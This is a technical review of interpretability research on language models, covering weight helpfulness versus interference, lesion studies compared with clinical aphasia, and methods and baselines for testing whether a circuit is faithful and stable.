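In a separate sample of 1,111 weights, chosen to cover the whole range of effectiveness, the least effective weights had almost no effect on the loss. Helpful and harmful weights were mixed in the middle of the range. The most effective weights were all helpful, and in each of the six families the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful weight. Turner and colleagues find this intuitive, because correcting the most consequential weights lowers the loss much more than correcting those that barely affect the output.

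The helpfulness formula makes this more precise for weights that lead to logits. In the example of a weight that adds 3 to a logit, let q be how often the promoted token really comes next. The average helpfulness is 3q − 0.0095, which we can rewrite as

(3 × 0.01 − 0.0095) + 3 × (q − 0.01)

The first part, about 0.02, is the exact KL divergence that effectiveness approximates, and it can never be negative. The second part depends on whether the model's probability of 1% is right. If it is, the second part is zero and the weight is as helpful as it is effective. If the token comes next 5% of the time, helpfulness is 0.14, and if it never does, helpfulness is −0.0095. Effectiveness is the same in all three cases, so it can't distinguish helpful weights from harmful ones. However, an effective weight is harmful only if the model's probabilities are wrong in the direction the weight pushes them.

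The probability the model gives a wrong token also limits how much harm a weight can do by promoting that token. If the probability is 1%, removing the weight can lower the loss by at most −log(0.99), about 0.01 nats, however large the weight is. The weight can do serious damage only where the model gives the wrong token a high probability, and training reduces those errors most strongly.

The same formula shows why sharing dimensions matters. Its second part is the gradient of the loss with respect to the virtual weight, multiplied by −w. If training could set each virtual weight separately, it could continue until every gradient was zero. The second part would then be zero on average, and no weight to a logit could be harmful on the training data. But in the real model, changing the embedding of "IN" to shrink its weight to "utions" would also change the weights from "IN" to everything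 else. Unfinished training could also explain some of the harm, since the model's loss was still falling when Turner and colleagues stopped training it.

### Cheaper scores for larger models

Helpfulness is expensive even in this tiny model, except for weights that lead directly to logits. Effectiveness is cheaper, but it doesn't scale well to the largest models for the other families. Ameisen and colleagues had earlier used two simpler scores, which appeared among the substitutes for the loss in the toy models. For a virtual weight V from a source feature with activation a_i to a target feature with activation a_j, they are the expected residual attribution (ERA) and its target-weighted version (TWERA):

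ERA = V × average of (a_i if a_j > 0, otherwise 0)

TWERA = V × average of (a_i a_j) / average of a_j

Both scores remove connections between features that are never active together. In an 18-layer research model, one feature promotes the names of games, but many of its largest virtual weights lead to features with no clear relation to games. Ranking the connections by TWERA brought many more sensible ones to the top. But TWERA also gave high scores to some connections with extremely small virtual weights, because it depends heavily on how often features are active together. Neither score handles suppression well, so both would miss much of what the negative weights into the newline feature do.

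Ameisen and colleagues also looked for unused connections among 1,000 features of the 18-layer model, over about 150 million tokens. Even among the largest 0.0001% of positive weights, a significant proportion joined features that were never active together. They said this suggests interference but does not prove it, because their sample might have lacked the text in which those connections matter. (The 2026 study describes this as a finding about Claude 3.5 Haiku, a larger Anthropic model.)

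Researchers avoided much of the interference in Claude 3.5 Haiku by studying a narrow task. They gave the model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept only the features that were active on at least ten of these sums. Most of the remaining connections made sense. For example, features for 6 + 9 and 7 + 8 fed into features that promote numbers ending in 5. The method depends on knowing in advance which inputs belong to the task, so it can't map the whole model.

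Turner and colleagues report that effectiveness and expected attribution give quite similar results, and doubt that a sharper score would help much. Anthropic's interpretability team may not test the measurement on a large model soon. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team has shifted its focus over the past year from decomposing whole models to work that could improve safety within about 18 months, such as tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour.

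### Removing one weight at a time

No edit to the model's parameters corresponds to removing a single virtual weight. The virtual weights from inputs to logits form a 5,120 by 4,096 matrix, but they all pass through 256 dimensions, so its rank is at most 256. Setting one entry to zero almost always raises the rank to 257, which is impossible for a model with a 256-dimensional residual stream. Helpfulness therefore measures a change to the expanded description of the model, not a change that training could have made.

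Removing weights one at a time also misses interactions between them. In *Matryoshka attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) raise this objection to the toy-model work by Olah and colleagues. They rebuilt the toy network with 128 features and 16 dimensions, and learned a score for each virtual weight to decide which ones to keep together. At each step, their method picks a random number k, mostly keeps the k weights with the highest scores, fades out the rest, and adjusts the scores to reduce the loss. Because k keeps changing, a single ranking has to work at every level of pruning.

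This ranking did much better than ranking by size, ERA, TWERA or how often features are active together. It also ranked the harmful weights, so the pruned network had a lower loss than the complete one. The objection applies equally to the helpfulness figures for the trained transformer. But the toy network has only 16,384 virtual weights, and Arora and colleagues didn't compare their method with effectiveness, so we don't know how much their method would change the results for a language model.

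### Would different units give a different answer?

The number of helpful weights depends on which units a researcher connects. Suppose 1,000 tokens end words, another 1,000 begin them, and the model has learned that an ending comes before a beginning. Expressing this one rule as connections between individual tokens takes 1,000 × 1,000 = 1 million weights, all of which could be helpful. With one unit for endings and one for beginnings, the rule would need only 1,000 + 1 + 1,000 = 2,001 connections. Turner and colleagues suspect that their model is still dense for this kind of reason, and that better units would help more than a better way of ranking the weights. They add that several of their transcoder's features respond to unrelated things, and that the four heads probably do too.

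One alternative is to divide up the parameters themselves. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes a method that splits the weight matrices of a four-layer language model, with about 67 million parameters, into simple components. For a given input, the method marks some components as unimportant and tries to ensure that any combination of them can be removed safely. About 6,500 to 7,000 components stayed in use, whether the researchers made half as many available as in the main run or four times as many. That stability is encouraging, but a deliberate search still found combinations of supposedly unimportant components whose removal drastically changed the output. The survey also notes that nobody has tested whether such methods can separate mechanism from interference when the interference is known. Turner and colleagues expect similar interference between the components, since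 these too communicate through the residual stream.

Other researchers want to return to the network's own neurons. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied what neurons contribute to the output as well as what activates them. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, promotes "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata goes further and argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the confusing neurons in InceptionV1, an early image model. He blames weak tools and problems with the architecture, and offers the broader claim about neural networks as a working hypothesis.

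If they are right, neurons might be better units than the transcoder's features, and the proportion of helpful weights could change. But the weight from "IN" to "utions" would still be interference, because it connects a token to a logit without passing through a neuron or a learned feature.

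## Do lesioned language models show separable functions?

Researchers have applied the neuropsychologists' reasoning to large language models. They damage a chosen set of units or weights, then test several abilities to see whether the model has separate parts for them. The best evidence would be a crossover between lesions that do similar amounts of overall damage. Any random lesions used for comparison should also resemble the chosen ones in layer and activation size. None of the main studies so far meets all these conditions.

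### Units that prefer sentences to non-words

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, borrowed a method that neuroscientists use to find the brain's language areas. They gave each model 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 non-words, and recorded every coordinate, or "unit", of the residual stream after each layer. They compared each unit's activations on the two kinds of input with a t-test, which divides the difference in average activation by a measure of its uncertainty. The units with the highest t-values made up the model's "language network". For example, Llama 3 8B has 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 units, so its top 1% contains about 1,311.

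They then ablated between 0.125% and 1% of the units in ten models and tested them on three language benchmarks. Ablating the top 0.125% lowered performance by about 0.8 standard deviations, compared with 0.1 for the same number of random units. Mistral 7B continued "The quick brown fox" with "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool" after losing its top 1%, but still wrote "jumps over the lazy dog" after a random lesion of the same size.

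The chosen units clearly matter more than typical ones, but no other ability survived their removal, so this isn't even a single dissociation between abilities. As AlKhamissi and colleagues point out, a model without these units can't understand its input, so it can't do any task posed in words. By contrast, people with damage confined to the brain's language areas can often still do arithmetic and reason about what others believe. Performance fell less on some language tasks than on others, perhaps because those tasks rely on other units. But a model that scores only slightly better than guessing on a task also has less performance to lose.

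They used similar methods to look for units specialised for demanding reasoning and for thinking about other people's beliefs. Ablating the top 1% of units had the predicted effect in three of ten models for reasoning and four of ten for beliefs. For reasoning, they predicted that performance would fall more on harder mathematics problems. General damage could have the same effect, just as Lashley's lesioned rats forgot complex mazes more easily than simple ones. Because they tested each lesion only on its own benchmark, the results couldn't show whether each one impaired its target ability more than the other.

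### Random lesions that do less damage

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2026), in *Are Formal and Functional Linguistic Mechanisms Dissociated in Language Models?*, argue that these results could come from outlier neurons, whose activations can be 20 times as large as those of other neurons in the same layer. They expect a search for differences in activation to find such neurons. Even rounding these neurons' values can ruin a model.

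The first part of this objection is weaker than it looks, because a t-value doesn't depend on scale. If a unit's activations were all 20 times as large, the difference between sentences and non-words and its standard error would both be 20 times as large, so the t-value would stay the same. Still, the selection didn't exclude outliers, and a random sample would usually miss them. If Llama 3 8B had three outliers in each layer, or 96 in total, a random sample of 164 units (0.125% of the model) would contain at least one only about 11% of the time.

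The effect of damage also depends on the layer. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (Roll, Kries and colleagues, 2026) found in tests of smaller models that damaging a single layer had almost no effect if the layer was more than about 70% of the way through the model. AlKhamissi and colleagues drew their random units from the whole model. A stricter control would use units from the same layers as the selected units, with similar activation sizes but no preference for sentences.

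A small lesion can also do so much damage that its effects reveal little about function. In *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026) zeroed about 1% of the weights in six multilingual models, choosing weights that mattered across languages. In Qwen2.5-7B, this raised perplexity from 6.75 to about 3.8 million. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model seems to be choosing between, so even guessing evenly among all of Qwen's tokens would give a much lower perplexity, about 150,000.

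Cui and colleagues also used the models' activations to predict the brain activity of 112 people listening to *The Little Prince* in English, Chinese or French. The lesion to shared weights reduced the correlation between predicted and actual activity by 60%, which is unsurprising given how badly it damaged the model.

The lesions to weights that mattered mainly for one language are more informative. They left the models largely working but selectively weakened predictions of brain activity in native speakers of that language. This kind of pattern produces a crossover, and comparing different lesions on the same listeners keeps task difficulty constant. But the lesions were matched only for the share of weights removed, which doesn't ensure equal damage. The scores also measure how well the models predict brain activity, not how well they use each language.

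### Circuits for formal and functional tasks

Hanna and colleagues compared circuits in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, instead of choosing units by their responses. Some tasks were formal: they tested the form of language, such as making a verb agree with its subject. Others were functional, such as recalling a country's capital or tracking which box contains an object. For each task, the researchers ranked the connections between components using integrated gradients. They kept the smallest set that preserved at least 85% of the model's performance when all other connections carried activations from a mismatched prompt.

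They measured the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of shared connections by the total number of distinct connections in the two circuits. If two circuits have 100 connections each and share 20, the overlap is 20/180, or 0.11. They also tested how well each circuit performed the other's task, on a scale where 1 is the intact model's performance and 0 is its performance on the mismatched prompt.

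| Circuits compared | Median overlap | Median performance on the other's task |
|---|---|---|
| Two formal | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Two functional | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One formal, one functional | 0.11 | 0.01 in one direction, 0.05 in the other |

If the models had a single language network like the one neuroscientists describe in the brain, the formal circuits should overlap much more with one another than with the functional ones, but they overlapped only slightly more. Some of the overlap came from a "backbone" of MLPs that appeared in every circuit, but excluding it lowered the median overlap across all tasks only from 0.11 to 0.10. The overlap also remained in Llama 3 8B when Hanna and colleagues replaced the sentences in the functional tasks with prompts such as "1842 < 18", so it did not come from posing those tasks in sentences.

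Some shared connections may reflect interference rather than shared work. Hanna and colleagues did not try to exclude such cases, and they argue that the methods used to find the brain's language network don't exclude them either.

The last column does show a crossover. Formal circuits typically did better than functional ones on formal tasks, and functional circuits did better on functional tasks. Task difficulty can't explain this, because each comparison is between circuits on the same task. The circuits differed in size, from 0.4% to 4.75% of the model's connections on average, but size alone should favour the same circuits on both kinds of task, unless extra connections do harm.

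However, the effect is small. The circuit for one formal task typically recovered only 11% of the model's performance on another. The separation was clearer for circuits made of whole components or individual neurons, but those circuits included about a quarter of the model. Hanna and colleagues suggest that formal tasks draw on a common pool of mechanisms, but that no single network is necessary for all of them.

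### A clinical score for two types of aphasia

Other researchers have tried to reproduce aphasia, a loss of language caused by brain damage. People with Broca's aphasia speak with effort and make grammatical errors but understand relatively well. People with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but often make little sense.

In *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) looked for units linked to each type of aphasia. They used OLMo, an ordinary transformer, and OLMoE, which has 64 alternative MLPs, called experts, in each layer and sends each token through eight of them. They trained copies of both models on transcripts from patients with either Broca's or Wernicke's aphasia, and ranked units by the size of the products of their weights and gradients during training. They then damaged up to 2% of the units,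 starting with the highest-ranked.

The models received a score from 0 to 100 on a text version of a clinical test, combining spontaneous speech, comprehension, repetition and naming. The intact models scored about 94, just above the clinical cutoff of 93.8. Damaging the chosen units lowered the score more than damaging the same number of random ones. In OLMoE, the Wernicke lesions lowered the score faster than the Broca lesions, but in OLMo both led to similar final scores.

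A total score can't show a crossover, or even a single dissociation. A model that has lost comprehension could have the same total as one that has lost fluent speech, and a gap between two totals shows only that one model did worse overall. The evidence for distinct types of aphasia is mainly the models' replies to one question, "How are you today?" OLMoE answered "Yes" after a Broca lesion, and OLMo answered "You are not an AI model" after a Wernicke lesion. A separate classifier usually recognised the intended type, but in text from the copies trained on patients' speech, not from the lesioned models.

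The random lesions matched the targeted ones only in the number of units. Units with large weights and gradients during training on patients' speech may be important for most other text too. For example, an expert that processes many tokens could rank highly for both types of aphasia. Wang and colleagues found that the two sets of units in OLMo had very similar profiles across tests of grammar. The greater harm from targeted lesions is therefore weak evidence that the units are related to a particular type of aphasia.

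### Different symptoms from attention and feed-forward lesions

Roll and colleagues scored symptoms separately in five models with about a billion parameters each. Every lesion zeroed between 25% and 100% of the weights in one attention or feed-forward (MLP) matrix in a single layer. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash then checked the models' answers to 20 prompts for 21 symptoms, such as unclear meaning and false starts.

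At the same layer and severity, the two kinds of lesion caused similar numbers of symptoms, about 1.35 per response for attention and 1.45 for feed-forward. To compare the patterns, Roll and colleagues calculated

distance = √(sum of squared differences in symptom rates)

Of the 35 ways to split the seven matrices into a group of three and a group of four, the split between feed-forward and attention gave the largest distance, 3.73 percentage points. The difference therefore seems to follow a real division in the architecture, but it is too small to identify individual lesions reliably. A classifier tested on models it hadn't seen was right about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

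But no symptom was much more common after attention lesions than after feed-forward lesions. The eight largest differences that Roll and colleagues list are all symptoms that were more common after feed-forward lesions, led by unclear meaning at 2.72 points. The squares of these eight differences add up to 13.4, out of a total of 3.73² = 13.9 for all 21 symptoms. That leaves about 0.5 for the other 13, so none of them can be more than about 0.7 points more common after attention lesions. Roll and colleagues write that attention damage particularly affects fluency, but false starts, one of their fluency symptoms, were 0.98 points more common after feed-forward damage. The results could therefore be a resource artefact, with feed-forward lesions simply doing more damage.

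Matching lesions for damage is therefore important, especially since raising the severity by one step changed the symptoms about as much (3.68 points). Roll and colleagues went further than the other lesion studies here by pairing attention and feed-forward lesions, in two of the models, that had similar effects on both the next-token probabilities and the final activations. The paired lesions' symptom profiles still differed by a median of 27.2 points.

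This figure compares individual lesions instead of averages, so it isn't comparable with 3.73. With 20 prompts, one response changes a symptom's rate by 5 points, so chance can produce large distances. In a related check on Gemma 3 1B, with fewer symptoms, lesions to one attention matrix differed from feed-forward lesions by 17.3 points on average. But repeating the same lesion with a different random choice of weights changed the profile by 13.5 points. Matching makes unequal damage a less likely explanation, but much of the remaining distance may be noise.

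The random lesions matched the targeted ones only in the number of weights. Removing one attention matrix from each of Gemma's first 13 layers cut the average response to about a tenth of its normal length, whereas zeroing the same number of random weights left the length unchanged. The scoring is also uncertain. A second language model's scores for some of the responses also differed between attention and feed-forward lesions, but they largely disagreed with the original scores on which symptoms were more common after which type of lesion.

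### Why the two aphasia studies disagree

Wang and colleagues conclude that lesions can reproduce clinical types of aphasia, while Roll and colleagues conclude that lesioned models fail in ways largely unlike patients. Wang and colleagues used patients' speech to choose what to damage, then tested whether this lowered a total score more than random damage did. Roll and colleagues damaged each matrix in turn and compared the full range of symptoms with 6,000 samples of human speech, 5,000 of them from people with aphasia. The two sets of data don't conflict, because a lesion can lower a total score without producing a patient's mix of symptoms.

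Roll and colleagues did find some resemblances to aphasia. They compared lesions to each of the seven matrices with five types of aphasia and with healthy speakers, using a similarity measure that equals 1 for identical patterns. Lesions to one feed-forward matrix scored 0.67 with Broca's aphasia. Only one of the 42 comparisons remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons. In that one, lesions to an attention matrix scored 0.81 with anomic aphasia, in which people have trouble finding words. But the same lesions scored 0.70 with healthy speakers, so the resemblance is hardly specific to aphasia.

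The contrast with patients is also hard to interpret because most of it existed before the models were lesioned. The table gives the average rate of symptoms in each category for extended text or speech.

| Symptoms | People's narratives | Lesioned models | Intact models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | 18.3% | 4.3% | 4.4% |
| Grammar | 17.7% | 1.3% | 1.1% |
| Fluency | 15.0% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| Word sounds | 4.6% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
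| Repetition, stock phrases and going off topic | 14.2% | 33.4% | 32.3% |

The lesioned models are much closer to the intact models than to people. Many of the lesions had little effect, and the models always chose the most likely next token, which encourages repetition. The averages therefore mostly compare people with ordinary small models and don't show whether a substantially damaging lesion could resemble a particular type of aphasia.

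### Naming errors shared with patients

In *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) asked whether a damaged model and patients struggle with the same items. They compared LLaVA 1.6, a 13-billion-parameter model that can describe images, with 88 people who had aphasia after a stroke, using the same 175 pictures as a naming test. They damaged the model one layer at a time by adding noise to the weights of randomly chosen units, and repeated the experiment with 50 random seeds.

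Yang and colleagues predicted that LLaVA's errors would match patients' errors that depend on meaning, but not those that depend on sound. They expected this because the model chooses among words with related meanings but has no stage that assembles a word from its sounds. The table shows how strongly the model's rate of each response correlated with the patients' rate across the pictures.

| Response | Example or description | Correlation |
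|---|---|---|
| Correct | "cat" for a cat | 0.50 |
| Unrelated word | no link in meaning or sound | 0.44 |
| No response | | 0.42 |
| Mixed | related in both meaning and sound | 0.41 |
| Nonword | similar in sound to the right word | 0.35 |
| Semantic | "dog" for a cat | 0.32 |
| Formal | "mat" for a cat | 0.11 |
| Neologism | a nonword unlike the right word | 0.08 |

The correlations for formal errors and neologisms were not statistically significant. Rarity alone doesn't explain this, since formal errors were more than twice as common as semantic ones (6.3% versus 2.7%). Severity doesn't explain the overall match either. The correlation for correct answers was between 0.42 and 0.50 for patients with mild, moderate and severe aphasia.

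The boundary between meaning and sound is less clear than predicted. Nonwords that resemble the right word also depend on sound, yet they did correlate. Yang and colleagues had made no firm prediction for them. The estimates for semantic and formal errors are also too uncertain to show that the two differ. Their 95% confidence intervals, 0.17 to 0.46 and −0.04 to 0.26, overlap. The result was stable across random seeds, but more seeds can't remove the uncertainty from having only 175 pictures.

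Item difficulty could explain much of the similarity between the model and the patients. Both had trouble with "stethoscope" and "microscope", which are less common words than "cat". But their errors usually differed. Excluding failures to respond, the patients' most frequent type of error didn't match the model's on any picture. For difficult pictures, patients tended to produce nonwords or similar-sounding words, while the model gave no response or a neologism. The experiment also added noise to random units, so it doesn't test whether the model has separate parts for different kinds of error. To test that, researchers would need to find two lesions that do similar overall damage but cause opposite patterns of error.

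## How is a whole circuit tested, and against what baseline?

Ablating one part at a time tests claims about single parts. To test a whole circuit, researchers usually keep it intact, ablate the rest of the model and measure how much remains of the behaviour the circuit is meant to explain. The score depends heavily on the ablation method, and it means little unless they know how well a wrong circuit would score.

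### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria to check their circuit, a set of 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small that completes the sentences about John and Mary. A circuit is faithful if it does the task about as well as the whole model, complete if it contains everything the model uses for the task, and minimal if it contains nothing else.

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, define normalised faithfulness as

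faithfulness = [m(circuit) − m(empty)] / [m(model) − m(empty)]

Here m is a score for the task, such as the logit difference, and "empty" is the model with every component ablated. Suppose m is 4 for the model, 3.4 for the circuit and 1 for the empty circuit. The circuit's faithfulness is (3.4 − 1)/(4 − 1), or 80%. Without subtracting the empty circuit's score, it would be 3.4/4, or 85%, and the empty circuit would get 25%.

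The score can exceed 100% if the ablated parts work against the behaviour. Suppose A raises the logit difference by 3, B raises it by 2, D lowers it by 1, and the empty circuit has a logit difference of 0. The whole model has a logit difference of 4, but a circuit of A and B has one of 5, so it scores 125%. Adding D brings the score down to 100%. A researcher who wanted the highest score would leave D out, although D is part of how the model produces its output.

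Wang and colleagues measured faithfulness as the plain difference in performance between the model and the circuit. The model's average logit difference was 3.56, and their circuit came within 0.46 of it, keeping 87%. A simpler circuit came within 0.1, so it would rank higher on faithfulness alone, even though it leaves out known parts of the mechanism, namely the backup heads and the heads that suppress copied names.

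To test completeness, they removed the same set of components K from the circuit and from the model:

incompleteness = |m(circuit without K) − m(model without K)|

A circuit that includes only one of two redundant components can be perfectly faithful. But if we remove that component from both the circuit and the full model, the circuit fails and the model still works, so the circuit's incompleteness is large.

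A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million possible sets K, so Wang and colleagues tried only some. Removing random sets, or whole groups such as the name movers, gave small differences for the full circuit and much larger ones for the simpler circuit. The hardest test was a deliberate search for sets with large differences. The full circuit did no better than the simpler one on this test, with differences of up to 3.09 for the full circuit and similarly large ones for the simpler circuit.

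The minimality test also uses sets, because a component with a backup may seem useless until the backup is removed. A component passes if, for some set K, removing it along with K gives a clearly different result from removing K alone. Every head in the circuit changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value, which is a lenient threshold.

Other researchers measure completeness more simply, by ablating the circuit and checking how well the rest of the model does the task. *Sheaf Discovery* does this, and so do Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) in *Sparse Transformer*. They trained a small language model on children's stories and allowed only eight neurons per layer to be active at once. Given "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model predicts "eat" with probability 0.98. A circuit of 11 neurons kept 95% of that probability on its own, and ablating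 those neurons left 20% of it. So the circuit is nearly sufficient for the prediction, but the rest of the model still gives "eat" some probability without it.

### Causal scrubbing

A list of components doesn't show what each one does. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, present causal scrubbing as a way to also test hypotheses about what information each part of a model carries and how the model combines it. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* explains the main idea, which is that such a hypothesis implies which activations we can swap without changing the behaviour.

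For example, suppose a model reads three numbers and says whether the sum of the first two is odd or even. Components A, B and C each read one number. The hypothesis is that A and B matter only through whether their numbers are odd or even, and that C doesn't matter. On the prompt (3, 8, 5), the test works like this:

1. Replace A's output with its output on a random prompt whose first number is odd, such as (7, 2, 4).
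2. Replace B's output with its output on a random prompt whose second number is even, such as (1, 6, 9).
3. Replace C's output with its output on any random prompt.
4. Run the rest of the model and check whether it still answers "odd".
5. Repeat this for many prompts and compare the average performance with the intact model's.

In a deeper model, the researcher works backwards from the output and applies the same rule to each component's inputs. If an early component feeds two later ones, each later component gets its own replacement. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) note in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, which often makes the method impractical.

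If performance drops, at least one of the permitted swaps changed something the model uses, so the hypothesis is wrong or incomplete. For example, if accuracy falls from 98% to 74% on a task where guessing would give 50%, the swaps preserve half of the model's advantage over guessing. The drop doesn't show which swap caused it, and some of it may come from combining activations that never occur together.

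If performance doesn't drop, the strength of the evidence depends on how much the hypothesis allowed the researcher to swap. A hypothesis that every detail of every activation matters allows no swaps, so it always passes.

### How the ablation method changes the score

Miller and colleagues list six choices in testing a circuit:

- how finely to divide the model
- whether to ablate components, connections or whole paths
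- what replacement values to use
- which token positions to ablate
- whether to destroy the normal signal or restore it
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else

Seven earlier studies had used seven different combinations of test settings. Miller and colleagues retested the John and Mary circuit. Wang and colleagues had found that this circuit kept 87% of the logit difference when they mean-ablated the other heads at specific token positions.

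| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections instead of whole components | Much higher |
| Use activations from another prompt instead of averages | Lower, though not clearly so for connections |
| Ablate at every token position | Lower |
| Compute the averages from more prompts | Higher |
| Use only prompts where the right name comes second | Higher |

Ablating connections at specific positions best matches the circuit that Wang and colleagues described, but it gave a median score well over 100%.

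The score also depends on whether the averaging is done before or after the division. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Averaging first gives 2/2.05, or 98%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt gives 75% and 1,000%, which average about 538%. Miller and colleagues found individual scores in the tens of thousands of percent. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) attributes such extremes mainly to prompts on which the intact model barely shows the behaviour, rather than to faults in the circuit. But scores for the middle half of the prompts also spanned up to 50 percentage points, so a circuit with a good average can still describe the model poorly on many individual prompts.

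The choice of ablation can also change which circuit is correct. Miller and colleagues studied tiny transformers that a program called Tracr had compiled from known algorithms. In one, a connection carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every prompt. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the connection belongs in the circuit. Replacing the activation with one from another prompt preserves the information, so under that ablation the connection isn't needed. An earlier study had penalized three discovery algorithms for missing connections like this one. When Miller and colleagues defined the correct circuits using the same type of ablation as the algorithms, all three recovered them perfectly.

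They conclude that the ablation partly defines the task. For the John and Mary sentences, zero ablation also tests how the model predicts that a name should come next, while mean ablation treats that prediction as given. A faithfulness score is therefore evidence for a specific claim, so researchers should choose the ablation that fits the claim before they see the score.

### Statistical tests of six circuits

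Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned similar criteria into statistical tests:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit should outperform the model on about half of the prompts, here between 40% and 60%.
- **Independence:** with the circuit ablated, the remaining model's performance should be statistically unrelated to the intact model's.
- **Minimality:** removing a connection from the circuit should matter more than removing an irrelevant one. For comparison, they added random paths to the circuit and removed connections from those.

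They applied the tests to two circuits in Tracr models and four that researchers had found in trained transformers. The induction circuit continues repeated sequences, and the docstring circuit predicts variable names in the documentation of Python code. The greater-than circuit completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
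|---|---|---|---|
| Both Tracr circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| John and Mary | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The circuits that failed every test come from GPT-2 small, while the induction and docstring circuits come from toy transformers. Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the connections in the greater-than circuit, and about 20% of those in the John and Mary circuit, without making either circuit much less faithful.

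A circuit that does very slightly worse than the model on every prompt fails the equivalence test, but one with large errors in both directions can pass. Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the test didn't detect a difference, and Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often these tests miss a real one.

### Random circuits

A circuit that fails these tests can still be more faithful than a random one. Shi and colleagues compared each circuit with 100 random circuits, built from random paths between input and output. The greater-than circuit and the John and Mary circuit were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. The induction and docstring circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 30%. The size of the random circuits matters because a large one often includes the whole circuit under test.

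Ablating any of the four circuits also did more damage than ablating random circuits of the same size from the rest of the model. However, ablating the John and Mary circuit or the greater-than circuit did more damage than ablating the entire model when the replacement activations came from a similar prompt, though not with zero ablation. Damage alone is therefore a poor measure of a circuit's quality.

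A stricter baseline is a random set of heads that matches the circuit's layers as well as its size. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) examines how a language model learns labels from examples in its prompt. A circuit of 79 heads kept about 60% of the model's margin on this task. A random set of about the same size from the same layers did about as badly as keeping no heads, so the circuit's success didn't come from its size or depth alone. A larger circuit of 189 heads did better than the intact model, which suggests that the omitted heads hurt performance on balance, like D in the earlier example.

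### Randomly initialised networks

Comparing a circuit with random circuits shows whether its components are special within a trained model. Researchers can also apply the same method to a network that has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from an experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis, without correction for the number of comparisons, found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions.

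The paper proposes repeating an analysis on B copies of a network with random weights and calculating

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

If none of 20 random networks scores as high as the trained one, p is 1/21, or about 0.048.

The paper's own experiments use probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read information from activations. Probes could tell positive from negative film reviews better than chance from every layer of BERT, an early language model, but no layer did significantly better than the same layer in 100 randomised copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than the copies. The comparison measures what training added, so the other layers may still contain part-of-speech information, much of which is present in the words themselves and survives random processing.

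For circuits, the score in the formula could be faithfulness. According to the paper, circuit discovery can also produce plausible explanations of random networks. Beating a random network is still a weak test, as the paper acknowledges. It also doesn't show that a circuit is the only one that fits, a problem the next section discusses.

### Repeating the discovery on new data

A circuit can beat both baselines and still depend on the particular prompts used to find it. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, repeated circuit discovery on 100 datasets, each made by drawing prompts at random from the original set, with repeats allowed. The average overlap between circuits (shared connections divided by all connections in either circuit) was 0.561 across three models and three tasks. Two circuits of 100 connections each would share about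 72 at this level of overlap.

Part of the instability comes from the model. In GPT-2 small, the exact effect of patching a connection typically varied between prompts by about half the average effect. Gradient attribution increased this variation, often to more than the average. When only the top connections are kept, small changes in score can then produce different circuits.

Changing the settings of the discovery method had even larger effects. On the John and Mary task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, one circuit shared only one connection with the median circuit, an overlap of 0.071. The two circuits had nine and six connections, and both disagreed with the model on 69% of prompts. This is better evidence that the method failed there than that the model has two different mechanisms. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap is above 0.8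 over at least 100 resampled datasets.

Better attribution can make circuits more stable. Wu and colleagues modified a form of integrated gradients that moves gradually from the corrupted prompt to the clean one. The usual score multiplies the average gradient by the total change in an activation. Their version multiplies the gradient at each step by the change during that step, then adds the products. Suppose an activation stays at 0 in the first step and rises to 4 in the second, and the gradients are 1 and 3. The usual score is 4 × 2 = 8, and theirs is 1 × 0 + 3 × 4 = 12. The new circuits were at least as stable as the old ones and about as faithful.

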